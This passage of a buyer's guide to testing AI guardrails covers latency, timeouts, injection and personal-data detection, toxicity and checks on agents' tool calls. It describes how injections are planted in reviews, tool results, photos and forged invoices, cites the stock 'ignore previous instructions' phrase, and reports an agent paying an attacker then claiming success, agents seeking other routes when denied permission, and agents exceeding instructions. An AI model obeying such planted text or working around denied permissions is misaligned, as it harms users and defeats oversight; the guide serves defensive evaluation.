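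NVIDIA's published timings have the same problem. The mean time to first token was 0.55 seconds with streaming and 3.68 seconds without, but the streaming test used the default setting, so it didn't measure how fast the software is when it checks the text first.

Smaller chunks can also lower recall, because the guard has less text to judge. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default interval of 50 characters, or roughly a dozen tokens, and few forbidden answers are recognisable that early. Testers should measure recall at the chunk size the product will use, and include violations that span two chunks. Each time the guard blocks a response, they should also record how much of the forbidden text had already reached the screen and whether the application removed it. NVIDIA's software ends a blocked stream with an error message, and the application's developers have to decide what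 the customer sees next.

### A protocol

1. Take a random sample of real requests, including the longest ones. Guards generally take longer to read longer text, so a test made of one-line questions will underestimate the delay.
2. Send each request with and without the guard, in random order, from the place where the application will run. Record the time to first token and the total time for each pair.
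3. Repeat the test at the number of simultaneous requests expected on an ordinary day and on the busiest one. Send the requests on a schedule, because a program that waits for each answer before sending the next request can hide a queue.
4. Time cold starts separately. A hosted guard may shut down when nobody is using it, and the next customer has to wait while it loads.
5. Report allowed and blocked requests separately.
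6. Make the guard time out on purpose and record what the application does.

The third step matters because queues grow much faster than traffic. In a standard model of a single server with random arrivals and varying service times, a check takes s/(1 − u) on average, where s is the average time without queueing and u is the share of time the server is busy. An 80 ms check takes an average of 160 ms when the server is busy half the time, and 800 ms when it is busy 90% of the time. zihaoliu's test couldn't measure this queueing delay because it sent one request at a time, 40 seconds apart.

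Measuring blocked requests separately is important because blocking a request early can be faster than answering it. Suppose the shop's input check adds 0.3 seconds to every harmless request, but responds to an attack after 0.3 seconds instead of 4.5. If the guard blocks a tenth of the requests in the test, the average added latency is 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 4.2, or about −0.15 seconds. Blocks, including false ones, lower the average, so the guard appears to speed up the service even though every customer it lets through waits longer.

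Wang and colleagues found that some input guards had negative added latency on attacks, meaning the system responded faster with the guard than without it. In zihaoliu's test, where half the prompts were attacks, NeMo Guardrails raised the median response time by 443 ms, though this difference could have been chance. The guarded system answered direct attacks slightly faster than the unguarded one (1,638 ms against 1,756 ms) but took roughly 600 to 960 ms longer on harmless requests. A shop should use the figures for harmless requests, since they make up nearly all of its traffic.

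### When the guard doesn't answer in time

Developers set a limit on how long an application waits for a verdict, and choose whether it then refuses the request or lets it through unchecked. *AWS Bedrock Guardrails*, a set-up guide for a gateway called AISIX, gives an example with a limit of 2,000 ms. The example is configured to refuse requests when the guard fails, and the operator can choose a different setting for inputs and outputs.

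Either choice changes the guard's error rates. Suppose 1% of checks time out. If the shop lets those requests through, a guard with a recall of 90% catches only 89.1% of attacks. If it refuses them, nearly 1% of legitimate requests fail on top of the guard's ordinary false blocks. When timed-out requests are let through, attackers can also get past the guard by slowing it down with very long messages or heavy traffic. Refusing timed-out requests avoids this, but then an outage at the guard's vendor also stops the shop's assistant.

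The buyer should check what happens by default when the guard fails to run, because the setting's name may be misleading. OpenAI's *Quickstart* describes a default "fail-safe" mode in which the application carries on as if the guard had found nothing. A stricter setting raises an error instead. The right choice depends on the request. For example, the shop might let through a question about kettles but refuse a refund until the guard is working again.

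### Sixty checks in one task

Delays that customers barely notice in a chat add up when an agent does a long task. Suppose an agent takes 30 steps, and a guard checks both the proposed tool call and the tool's response at each step. If each check takes 80 ms, the 60 checks add 4.8 seconds. The two checks in a step usually can't run at the same time, because the response doesn't exist until the call has gone through.

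Long runs are also more likely to include a slow check. Each check has a 1% chance of exceeding the 99th-percentile delay, so if the chances are independent, about 45% of runs with 60 checks will include at least one delay that long (1 − 0.99⁶⁰). To keep 95% of runs free of slow checks, no more than about one check in 1,170 could be slow, so a buyer with long-running agents should ask for the 99.9th-percentile delay. Slow checks tend to occur together when a server is overloaded, so the real share of affected runs will probably be lower than 45%, but some runs will include several.

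### Measured delay and memory

Wang and colleagues timed their guards on harmless prompts, using powerful H800 graphics cards. Most added no more than about half a second. Prompt Guard, Llama Guard and the perplexity filter added almost nothing, while GuardReasoner and GradientCuff were by far the slowest. The same model always added more delay as an output guard than as an input guard.

They also measured the increase in peak graphics memory, which matters because a guard that uses a lot of memory may need its own expensive graphics card. GuardReasoner used the most, while Prompt Guard and GradientCuff used almost none.

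In the SelfGrader paper, Zhang and colleagues timed many of the same guards on a different graphics card, the RTX A6000, and got very different results. The unguarded model took 0.86 seconds to answer.

| Input guard | Delay in Wang and colleagues' test | Delay in Zhang and colleagues' test | Memory in Zhang and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Negligible | 0.20 s | 21.5 GB |
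| Llama Guard | Negligible | 0.71 s | 22.2 GB |
| Prompt Guard | Negligible | 10.28 s | 1.1 GB |
| GuardReasoner | Among the slowest | 11.90 s | 15.3 GB |
| GradientCuff | Among the slowest | 39.76 s | 1.8 GB |

Prompt Guard is tiny, so its ten-second delay probably comes from how the researchers ran it. GuardReasoner used the most memory in one test and less than Llama Guard in the other. Software settings might explain this, since some programs that run language models reserve most of a graphics card's memory in advance. Buyers can't use either set of figures to predict the delay on their own equipment.

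SelfGrader, Zhang and colleagues' own guard, is designed to get a language model's judgement without waiting for it to write an answer. It asks the model to grade a prompt's harmfulness from 0 to 100 and reads the probability the model assigns to each number. It does the same for harmlessness, then combines the two scores. SelfGrader added 0.77 seconds and let through 2.5% of attacks on average, compared with 24.1% for GuardReasoner. It needed only 0.6 GB of extra memory because it reused the protected model. Operators can use this method only if they have access to the model's probabilities, which many hosted models don't provide in full.

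### Reasoning without writing it down

Reasoning guards are slow because they write their reasoning one token at a time. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) tried to keep the accuracy of such a guard without writing out the reasoning. They started with ARBITER, which writes the most plausible innocent reading of a prompt, then the most plausible harmful one, and compares them. They trained a second guard, LR-Guard, to imitate ARBITER's internal activity at each of these stages using 32 special tokens. LR-Guard processes all 32 at once and then writes only its verdict and a short explanation. To let people inspect a decision, another component can reconstruct the reasoning as text.

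These are the times per prompt on an H100 card.

| | One prompt at a time | Batches of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| ARBITER, verdict and explanation | 9,821 ms | 664 ms |
| LR-Guard, verdict and explanation | 505 ms | 61 ms |
| LR-Guard, verdict only | 70 ms | 25 ms |
| LR-Guard, with reasoning reconstructed | 2,800 ms | 145 ms |

LR-Guard took 505 ms to check a single prompt, 19 times as fast as ARBITER. It spent most of that time writing the explanation, so an operator who needs only a verdict can avoid most of the delay. In the 60-check agent example, ARBITER would add nearly ten minutes, LR-Guard about 30 seconds, and LR-Guard without the explanation about four seconds.

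Islam and colleagues calculated their batch figures by dividing the time for a batch by the number of prompts in it, so 61 ms per prompt means that the whole batch took about 3.1 seconds. If all the verdicts arrive together, each customer waits about 3.1 seconds. The per-prompt figure is useful for estimating how many cards an operator needs, but it doesn't measure how long a customer waits.

LR-Guard is faster than ARBITER with little loss of accuracy. Islam and colleagues tested versions of both systems, each trained on one of three datasets, on all three datasets. LR-Guard's F1 was within 1.5 points of ARBITER's in all nine combinations of training and test data, and higher in six. A buyer would still need to compare the two systems' recall at the same false-block rate.

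### A cheap check for everyone and a costly one for a few

Another way to save time and money is to use an expensive guard only on suspicious requests. Cunningham and colleagues built Anthropic's second generation of Constitutional Classifiers this way. They began with an "exchange classifier", a language model that reads the question and answer together as the protected model writes the answer. It resisted attacks better than the previous design, which judged questions and answers separately, but needed 50% more computing.

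They then put a smaller classifier, about a third of the size, in front of it to check all traffic and pass on only the suspicious part, about 10%. In the final version, a detector called a linear probe does the first check with even less compute. It calculates a weighted sum of the protected model's internal activity, which the model produces anyway, so the probe adds almost no compute. It passes on about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two scores.

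| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) |
|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 |
| Exchange classifier on all traffic | 150 |
| Small classifier first, then a larger one | 27.8 |
| Probe first, then a classifier | 3.5 |

The first-generation paper reported that the classifiers added 23% to the compute needed to run the model. If that also holds for the previous-generation system in this comparison, the final version adds less than 1%. Putting a small classifier in front gave a system that reduced compute by a factor of 5.4 relative to the exchange classifier. A newer classifier model and more efficient software accounted for a factor of three, and screening for a further factor of about 1.8.

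These figures measure computation, and Cunningham and colleagues don't report the delay in seconds. A two-stage system also delays some requests much more than others. Suppose the first check takes 20 ms and the second takes 500 ms. If 5.5% of requests go on to the second check, the average delay is about 48 ms, but those requests take 520 ms. The median would be 20 ms, and if only 4% went on, even the 95th percentile would be 20 ms. The final system refuses about 0.05% of queries, so it allows roughly 109 of every 110 that reach the second check. Many of these probably come from people such as chemists, whose ordinary questions look suspicious, so a tester should time those users' requests separately.

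### What speed costs in recall

The second check can't catch an attack that the first one misses. If the first sends 95% of attacks to the second, and the second catches 96% of those, the system's recall is 91%. Cunningham and colleagues set the small classifier's threshold low enough to send on the vast majority of their test attacks, and the final system still did well against human attackers. An operator who raises that threshold to save money will lower the system's recall, and tests of the second classifier alone won't show the drop.

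Other ways of saving time carry the same risk. A guard that reads only the start of a long document will miss an instruction at the end, and with a short time limit, more requests go unchecked or fail. Recall and delay should therefore come from the same test, with the same chunk size, time limit and amount of text. If a vendor measures recall with full reasoning switched on and delay with it switched off, the results don't show both recall and delay for either configuration.

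Extra computing costs money even when users don't notice the delay. In zihaoliu's test, NeMo Guardrails used 65% more tokens per request than the unguarded system because it made extra language model calls before and after each answer. zihaoliu concluded that the extra tokens were a bigger drawback than the delay. At high traffic, the extra calls could also cause delays, since model providers limit how many calls a customer can make per minute.

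## Does the guard cover injection, personal data and toxic content?

Guards with the same feature list can differ widely in how well they protect a service. All three cloud platforms in Unit 42's 2025 comparison offered filters for harmful content, prompt attacks and personal data, but their input filters caught 53%, 91% and 93% of the same jailbreak prompts. A feature list shows only what the vendor meant the guard to detect, so a buyer also needs to know how often the guard detects it and in what kind of text.

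Unit 42 made the comparison fairer by putting the same language model behind all three platforms and using only attacks that human reviewers had confirmed as successful jailbreaks. Role play accounted for most of the misses on every platform, including 42 of Platform 1's 51. Harmless code reviews set off every input filter at least once.

But every attack was a single typed message, so the results don't cover instructions hidden in documents or leaks of personal data. The figures for output filters are unreliable. With the input filters off, the model itself refused 109 of the 123 attacks, which left 14 harmful answers for the output filters to catch. Two tables in the article disagree on how many they caught, with one showing 9, 13 and 8 for the three platforms and the other showing 2, 1 and 0. Platform 1's input figures don't add up either, since 65 blocked and 51 missed leaves seven prompts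 unexplained. Unit 42's parent company sells rival products, so it has a commercial reason to find gaps in the platforms' built-in filters. Nobody else can check the results because the article doesn't name the platforms.

### The coverage table

A coverage table has a row for each threat and a column for each combination of channel, language and format that the service accepts. Each cell holds the recall and the false-block rate for that combination, or the word "untested". This is an invented example for the kettle shop:

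| Recall / false-block rate | Typed message, English | Typed message, Bengali | Review or e-mail, English | Text in a photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 92% / 0.5% | 41% / 2% | 64% / 3% | untested |
| Personal data | 96% / 1% | 70% / 2% | 90% / 1% | untested |
| Toxic content | 90% / 1% | untested | 88% / 2% | untested |

Each cell needs both a recall figure and a false-block rate, measured on the kind of text named in its column. A vendor's promise is not enough. Unit 42's results would fill one cell for each platform, in the jailbreak row and the typed English column. A service that accepts encoded text also needs columns for that, and an agent's tool calls need a separate test.

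### Injection, channel by channel

Wang and colleagues tested jailbreak guards on 203 injection samples, and the guards filtered out only a modest share. This result belongs in the column for typed messages because the samples came from a public dataset of standalone prompts published by the company deepset. The test included no harmless prompts, so the cell still lacks a false-alarm rate.

Results for typed prompts may not hold for documents. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three detectors on e-mails and tables with an instruction added at the end, using thresholds set to block 1% of harmless standalone prompts. All three were poor at detecting instructions that change how the model answers, such as a command to reply in emoji. The attacks they missed scored an average of about 0.01 or less on a scale from 0 to 1, so a system that sends only borderline cases to a slower guard would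 let them through without a second check.

A single column for "documents" is also too broad. Liu compared 15 injection detectors on tool results from AgentDojo and τ-bench and on BIPIA, a benchmark that hides instructions in e-mails, tables and answers to coding questions. The table shows recall for five detectors at a false-block rate of 1% on each benchmark.

| Detector | E-mails, tables and code (BIPIA) | Tool results (AgentDojo) | Tool results (τ-bench) |
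|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |

PIGuard ranked first of the 15 detectors on BIPIA but 13th on AgentDojo. An earlier Mozilla.ai comparison, which used BIPIA's e-mails and tables, had concluded that PIGuard detects indirect injection effectively. The detectors ranked quite differently even between the two sets of tool results, AgentDojo and τ-bench, possibly in part because the two format their data differently and Liu used different attacks in each.

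PIGuard's training data helps explain its results. The data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs but none of the attacks in Liu's main test. It also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool results containing those 53 instructions and 55.8% of those containing the other nine, so having seen the instructions in training didn't help. Detection seems to depend on whether the training text has the same form as the text being checked. Horizon-Labs, which trained on instructions planted in documents and tool results, did best on both agent benchmarks.

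A buyer should therefore test the guard on the service's own tool results, and can copy Liu's method. A script makes the tool calls needed to complete each task correctly, without using a language model. It runs once with clean data and once with an instruction planted where an outsider could write, such as a product name or review. Any result that differs between the two runs contains the injection, and the clean run supplies the harmless results.

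Some of the planted instructions in the test should be plain requests. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, tested Prompt Guard 2 in front of GPT-4o. When the injection was a plain request, attacks succeeded 34.4% of the time without the guard and 33.8% with it. When the request followed a stock sentence telling the model to ignore its previous instructions, the guard cut attack success from 38.6% to 0.1%. A test that used only stock phrases would make this guard look nearly perfect, but an attacker who adapts would leave the phrase out.

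### One web page in four formats

An agent may read a web page as HTML (the page's code), Markdown (simplified text), an accessibility tree (a list of the page's elements, made for screen readers) or a screenshot. For *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 38,675 pairs of pages in all four formats. Each pair has a page containing an injection and a clean copy of that page. Most of the injections came from real websites. The table gives recall and false-block rates on the test pages, with recall calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

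| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% / 1.4% | 94% / 7.4% | 92% / 5.8% | 93% / 6.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% / 14.3% | 97% / 15.1% | 96% / 13.8% | untested |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 95% / 48.4% | 72% / 28.8% | 90% / 39.5% | 25% / 6.7% |

GPT-5.4 nano caught 95% of the injections in HTML but only a quarter of the same injections in screenshots. A buyer whose agent works from screenshots would learn little from the HTML result. GPT-6 Astra had high recall in every format tested but wrongly flagged about one clean page in seven.

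Chen and colleagues built BrowseSafe-Guard, a pair of small detectors, one for text and one for screenshots. Several of the researchers work for Perplexity, which makes a browser agent. They trained the detectors on other pages from the same collection as the test pages, which Liu's results suggest is a large advantage. The test may also overstate every detector's recall, because the researchers kept an injection from a real website only if a panel of three language models mostly recognised it. This made attacks that such models tend to miss rare in the test.

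A model that can spot injections still needs a guard. Chen and colleagues also gave 15 of the models ordinary tasks on the attacked pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that page when asked only to look for attacks.

### Harmless text that gives orders

An injection guard has to let through ordinary text that contains instructions, such as a kettle manual that tells the reader to unplug the kettle before cleaning it, or a colleague's e-mail asking for a report by Friday. Wang, Chen and colleagues point out that AgentDojo includes an e-mail with a to-do list for the week, and that a filter that deleted every command would destroy it. Some false blocks are harder to explain. For example, PIGuard gave the maximum risk score to a tool result that only confirmed a password change.

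The best-known test of this problem is NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts that Li and Liu built in *InjecGuard* (2024). Each prompt contains one, two or three words that are common in injection attacks, such as "ignore". A typical question is whether a programmer can ignore a warning in their code. Li and Liu also tested the guards on other harmless prompts and on attacks.

| Guard | NotInject prompts blocked | Other harmless prompts blocked | Attacks caught |
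|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |

Prompt Guard caught nearly all the attacks because it blocked nearly everything. Llama Guard 3 blocked only one NotInject prompt, but it looks for harmful content rather than injections and missed most of the attacks. Li and Liu built InjecGuard themselves and later renamed it PIGuard. Its training data included 1,000 harmless sentences that GPT-4o mini wrote from the same instructions it had used to write NotInject, so its NotInject results probably make it look better than it is.

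More recent guards for harmful content also react to these words. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), IBM's Granite guard wrongly flagged two of the 113 prompts with one trigger word and 12 of the 113 with three. Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged none with one trigger word and four with three.

NotInject tests typed prompts, and its results don't carry over to other channels. PIGuard blocked 12.7% of the NotInject prompts, but it blocked more than twice that share of AgentDojo's harmless tool results in Liu's tests. Formatting was part of the problem. When Liu removed the field names from a set of tool results and left only the values, PIGuard's false-block rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7% with almost no change in recall at the default threshold.

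### Personal data

Suppose a member of the shop's staff writes this note:

*Send Maria Lopez Garcia's new kettle to 14 Mill Lane, Ludlow, and ring her on 01632 960147.*

Suppose a message contains a name, an address and a phone number. Testers call each stretch of text that holds an identifier a span. A detector marks "Maria Lopez", which is only part of the full name, as a name and the whole phone number as a phone number, but misses the address. Under exact scoring, a span counts only if it starts and ends in the right places, so the detector has found one of the three identifiers. Under partial scoring, any overlap with the right type counts, so it has found two.

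| Scoring | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 0.40 |
| Partial | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 0.80 |

A vendor could truthfully report either F1, but neither measures whether the note is safe to share. That depends on what the system does after detection. If it only detects, it records that the note contains personal data and leaves the text unchanged. If it masks, it replaces the marked spans, and the note becomes "Send NAME Garcia's new kettle to 14 Mill Lane, Ludlow, and ring her on PHONE." Anyone could still find the customer from the surname and address. If it blocks, detecting any one of the three identifiers is enough to stop the whole note.

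For blocking, the tester should count the messages in which the guard found at least one forbidden identifier. For masking, the tester should measure the share of messages in which the masks completely cover every identifier. That share can be much lower than recall. If a detector fully covers 95% of identifiers and its misses are independent, it will fully mask 86% of messages with three identifiers but only 29% of messages with 24.

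Blocking protects more data but does more harm when it is wrong. Customers have to give the shop an address to receive a kettle, so a guard that blocked every message containing an address would stop sales. The test should therefore include personal data that the policy allows, such as a customer's own order details.

*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 invented records in 25 languages. The records contain 51 types of personal data, and the full collection averages 24 identifiers per record. The most sensitive types include health, religion, criminal history and date of birth.

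| Detector | F1, partial | F1, exact | Recall on the most sensitive types (partial scoring) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.20 | 0.15 | 7% |
| GLiNER | 0.32 | 0.29 | 42% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.51 | 0.17 | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 77% |

The scoring rule changes the ranking. OpenAI's Privacy Filter was well ahead of GLiNER under partial scoring but well behind it under exact scoring, because it often found identifiers but marked the wrong boundaries, which matters a lot for masking. Microsoft's open tool Presidio, which relies on patterns and a standard name recogniser, caught 2% of incomplete identifiers, such as initials or the last four digits of an account number. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 84%.

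Presidio and the Privacy Filter have their own, shorter lists of categories, so they lose marks on the benchmark for missing types of data they don't try to find. Vats and colleagues also warn that the invented text may mention religion or health more clearly than real people do, which would help the language models. The recall figures for disguised identifiers include words such as "REDACTED", which are harmless to miss.

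A single recall figure can hide a complete failure on one type of data. *PIIBench* (2026) tested eight detectors with exact scoring, and Presidio found none of the 23 credit card numbers in the test, although it has a recogniser for them. Testers should count at least these groups separately:

- **National formats.** A detector that knows American social security numbers may not recognise a British or Indian identity number. Many such numbers contain a check digit, so invented ones must pass the same arithmetic as real ones, or a detector may be right to ignore them.
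- **Names.** Detectors in the REDACT tests were weak at separating given names from family names. Test names should include double surnames, patronymics and names that are also ordinary words.
- **Indirect identifiers.** "The only midwife in the village" contains no name or number but may identify one person. A tester can ask someone who knows the area to work out who each masked message is about.

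Combining patterns with language models may help because they have different strengths. In *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection* (2025), a system that combined them had a recall of 60.5% under exact scoring, compared with 43.7% for GPT-4o alone. That would still leave about two in five identifiers exposed or only partly masked.

### Toxic content

What counts as toxic depends more on the operator's policy than what counts as a phone number. A game for adults may allow swearing that a school would block, so the test labels have to follow the buyer's own rules.

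Many toxicity guards give a severity level instead of a yes or no. Suppose a guard uses 0 for harmless, 1 for rude, 2 for abusive and 3 for threatening, and the shop blocks levels 2 and 3. If the guard rates a threat as abusive, the shop still blocks it. If it rates "this kettle is bloody useless" as abusive, the shop blocks a fair complaint. The tester should record a person's rating and the guard's rating for each message, then count the errors that change whether the message is blocked. Overall agreement between the two sets of ratings gives the same weight to errors that don't change that decision.

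Quotation is a common cause of false blocks. A customer who reports that a delivery driver insulted them may have to repeat the insult. A matched pair would contain the same insult twice, once aimed at the assistant and once quoted in a complaint.

Reclaimed slurs are harder to classify because members of a group sometimes use them for themselves, while the same word from an outsider is abuse. The guard often has no information about who is writing, so it can't always get this right. The operator has to decide whether blocking the reclaimed use or allowing the abuse is worse, and the tester should count these cases separately so that they don't distort the main rates.

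Dialect can also raise the false-block rate for some customers. A phrase that is friendly in one dialect may sound rude in another, and a guard trained mostly on standard English may treat it as abuse. To measure this, testers can ask speakers of each dialect to write ordinary messages to the shop and agree on which are harmless. They can then compare the guard's false-block rate on the harmless messages with its rate on standard English versions of the same messages.

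### Other languages

A guard's recall in English is poor evidence of its recall in other languages. Most of the input guards that Wang and colleagues tested on Bengali jailbreaks let through more than half of them, but the researchers didn't run the same prompts in English, so the results don't measure how much of the failure is due to language. Matched translations can measure the gap in recall as well as in false-block rates. A request to reveal an address can be translated literally, but insults translate badly, so native speakers should write equivalents.

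A guard's results can depend on the language of the policy as well as the language of the message. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) describes work at Mozilla.ai on guards for a service that advises refugees. The guards gave different scores depending on whether the same policies were written in English or Farsi. Some guards also approved answers with claims they could not check, such as whether a charity exists. An operator that writes its policy in English and serves customers in Farsi should test that combination.

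A single conversation or page may also mix languages. In 24.4% of the BrowseSafe++ pairs, the injection and the page had no language in common, most often because the injection was in English and the page was not. Separate English and Russian tests wouldn't include an English command in a Russian review, so mixed text needs its own column.

### What an average hides

The eight measured cells in the shop's table have an average recall of 79%, but that excludes the four untested cells. If the guard catches nothing in those, the average over all 12 is 53%. A vendor could advertise the 79% figure, which would sound like fairly good protection.

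Even 53% would be the wrong number for injection, because attackers choose how to deliver the attack. Someone whose typed message fails can write the same instruction on a card and send a photo of it beside a broken kettle. If the guard can't read text in photos, its 92% recall on typed English gives no protection against this. Weighting the average by past attacks doesn't help, since attackers can move to a new channel as soon as the old one stops working.

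An average is more useful for accidents than for attacks. Customers who paste a card number into the chat by mistake aren't looking for a gap, so the shop can weight each cell by how often such mistakes occur there. For attacks, it should look at the worst cell an attacker can reach and count any untested cell as having zero recall. If the shop can't test photos before launch, it can close that channel by sending them to a person instead of the assistant.

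## How is the checking of an agent's actions tested?

A chatbot can do harm only through its words, but an agent can also pay a bill, delete a file or send a customer's address to a stranger. The same tool call can be right or wrong depending on who asked for it, so judging its text isn't enough. For example, a call that pays £180 to an account is correct if the shop's owner gave the account number, but the same call helps a thief if the number came from a forged invoice.

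Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* offers evidence of this from a real product. In auto mode, a language model approves or blocks the riskier actions of Anthropic's coding agent instead of the user. The developers tried a version that received the agent's tool calls but not the user's messages. It missed fewer dangerous actions than the released version, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

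### Rules, origins and judges

Fixed rules, such as the shop's £50 cap on refunds, limit which tools an agent may use and with what arguments. Some research systems set new limits for each task. In Progent, a language model writes rules based on the user's request and updates them as the task proceeds, and ordinary code enforces them. DRIFT plans the agent's steps in advance, and a language model checks whether each new action fits the plan.

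Another method tracks where each value in a tool call came from. ROPE blocks a call if a sensitive value, such as an account number, came from untrusted content rather than the user. CaMeL splits the work between two models. One writes a program from the user's request alone, while the other reads outside documents but can't call tools. Each tool call must also satisfy a policy on where its arguments can come from.

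A language model can also judge whether an action fits the user's task. The judge in auto mode receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations, which might persuade the judge to approve something dangerous, and the tool results, where an attacker could plant text. As a result, the judge can't determine where a value came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent supplies a job number, the agent may have looked it up or invented it.

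This judge wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, though with so few cases the true rate could be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that the developers examined, the judge had recognised the danger but wrongly treated a vague request as permission.

### A test case: paying a bill

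A test case needs a user's request, lists of permitted and forbidden effects, and a simulated environment whose final state the tester can inspect. Suppose the shop's owner asks an agent to pay an invoice that gives the amount and the account number.

| Part of the test | Contents |
|---|---|
| Request | Pay the packaging bill in the December invoice |
| Environment | A bank balance of £5,000, an invoice for £180, a list of suppliers' account numbers, an e-mail tool |
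| Permitted effects | One payment of £180 to the supplier |
| Forbidden effects | A payment to anyone else, a second payment, a change to the supplier list, an e-mail containing bank details |

After the run, a script checks the payments, the supplier list and the sent e-mails, because the agent's own report isn't reliable evidence. Ma and colleagues, whose AutoDojo benchmark tests agents against adaptive attacks, traced one attack on a bill-paying task. The static version contained an order to send money, and the text filter PIGuard removed nearly all of the attack's text. The adaptive version contained no orders and presented the attacker's account as an ordinary billing detail, and PIGuard let it through unchanged. The agent paid the attacker and reported that it had settled the bill.

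The tester should run several versions of the case. In the third row below, the owner tells the agent that the supplier has changed banks and types the new account number. The resulting call could be identical to the one in the second row, but here it is correct.

| Version | Correct verdict | Cap of £500 | Number must come from the owner | Number must be on the supplier list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
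| Genuine invoice | Allow | Allow | Block | Allow |
| Forged invoice | Block | Allow | Block | Block |
| Owner types a new number | Allow | Allow | Allow | Block |

None of these rules is right every time. A judge that receives only the request and the call would probably allow all three payments, since each looks like paying a bill. A rule that accepts a number if it is on the list or comes from the owner gets all three right, as long as an attacker can't alter the list.

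In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to create training data for a guard. They kept the history of a task the same up to the risky step, then generated one continuation in which the agent did something unsafe, one in which it refused, and one in which it found a safe way to finish. They also added harmless tasks that used the same tools, so that the guard wouldn't learn to treat a tool as dangerous in itself.

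### Single steps and whole runs

Scoring each step separately measures the share of forbidden actions the guard catches (its recall) and the share of permitted actions it blocks (its false-block rate). A forbidden action counts as caught only if the guard stops it before it takes effect. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) provides a benchmark for this, made by labelling each tool call in recorded runs. One part has 1,220 calls from AgentDojo, 352 of them unsafe. The false-block rates here are calculated from the paper's accuracy and recall figures.

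| Guard | Unsafe calls caught | Safe calls wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 62% |
| ShieldAgent | 97% | 54% |
| TS-Guard | 89% | 7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 2% | 1.5% |

Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, designed to judge text, missed most of the unsafe calls. GPT-4o caught them all but also blocked most of the safe ones. Mou and colleagues found that several guards treated an injection anywhere in the history as a reason to flag the next call, even when the agent had ignored it. They built TS-Guard themselves, but trained it on data from other benchmarks.

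Testing steps one at a time can't show what the agent does after one is blocked. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that agents look for another route when a user denies them permission. Permitted steps can also add up to something forbidden, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) discusses. For example, three £40 refunds on one order would each pass the shop's £50 cap but total £120.

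Tests that run the agent from start to finish measure the attack success rate and, in two ways, how useful the agent remains. Clean utility is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes with the guard on and no attack present. Utility under attack is the share of users' tasks it completes during an attack.

The way a system responds to a detected problem can also greatly affect how many tasks the agent completes. In Mou and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, an unguarded GPT-4o agent completed 26.9% of users' tasks under attack, and 56.2% of the attacks succeeded. A system that used TS-Guard and ended the run when it detected a problem cut attack success to 1.0%, but the agent completed only 20.8% of the tasks. When the agent instead received TS-Guard's explanation of the problem and could continue, 1.2% of attacks succeeded and it completed 42.8% of the tasks. The system that ended runs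 also had a text filter, which may account for some of its lower task completion.

Tests of guards on actions also need a comparison without the guard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an evaluation that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attacks on each of three Claude models succeeded. Only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the test could barely measure the guard's effect. On OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, automated review of actions cut the attack success rate from 19.0% to 5.8%.

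Some guards judge a run only after it has finished, which is useful for an audit but too late to stop a payment. Skill at judging finished runs may not carry over to judging single steps. Zheng and colleagues compared a guard called AgentDoG with the general model its developers built it from. AgentDoG had a higher F1 on finished runs (77.8% against 63.3%) but a lower one on single steps (61.1% against 69.2%). A buyer who wants to block actions should therefore ask for test results on single steps judged before execution.

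### What restricting actions costs

The AutoDojo tests on AgentDojo sort users' requests into three types. A fully specified request, such as one to change an address to one the user provides, names the action and all its details. Other requests name the action but leave details to outside content, as in the bill example. The vaguest requests, such as one to do everything on an online to-do list, leave the choice of action to outside content.

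The next table shows clean utility and the success of adaptive attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | Clean utility | Attack success: fully specified | Details left open | Action left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 32.3% | 60.5% | 79.2% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 43.9% | 17.3% | 31.1% | 54.2% |
| ProtectAI (filter) | 47.4% | 3.9% | 18.5% | 45.8% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 3.1% | 10.1% | 8.3% |
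| DRIFT | 49.1% | 3.9% | 8.0% | 4.2% |
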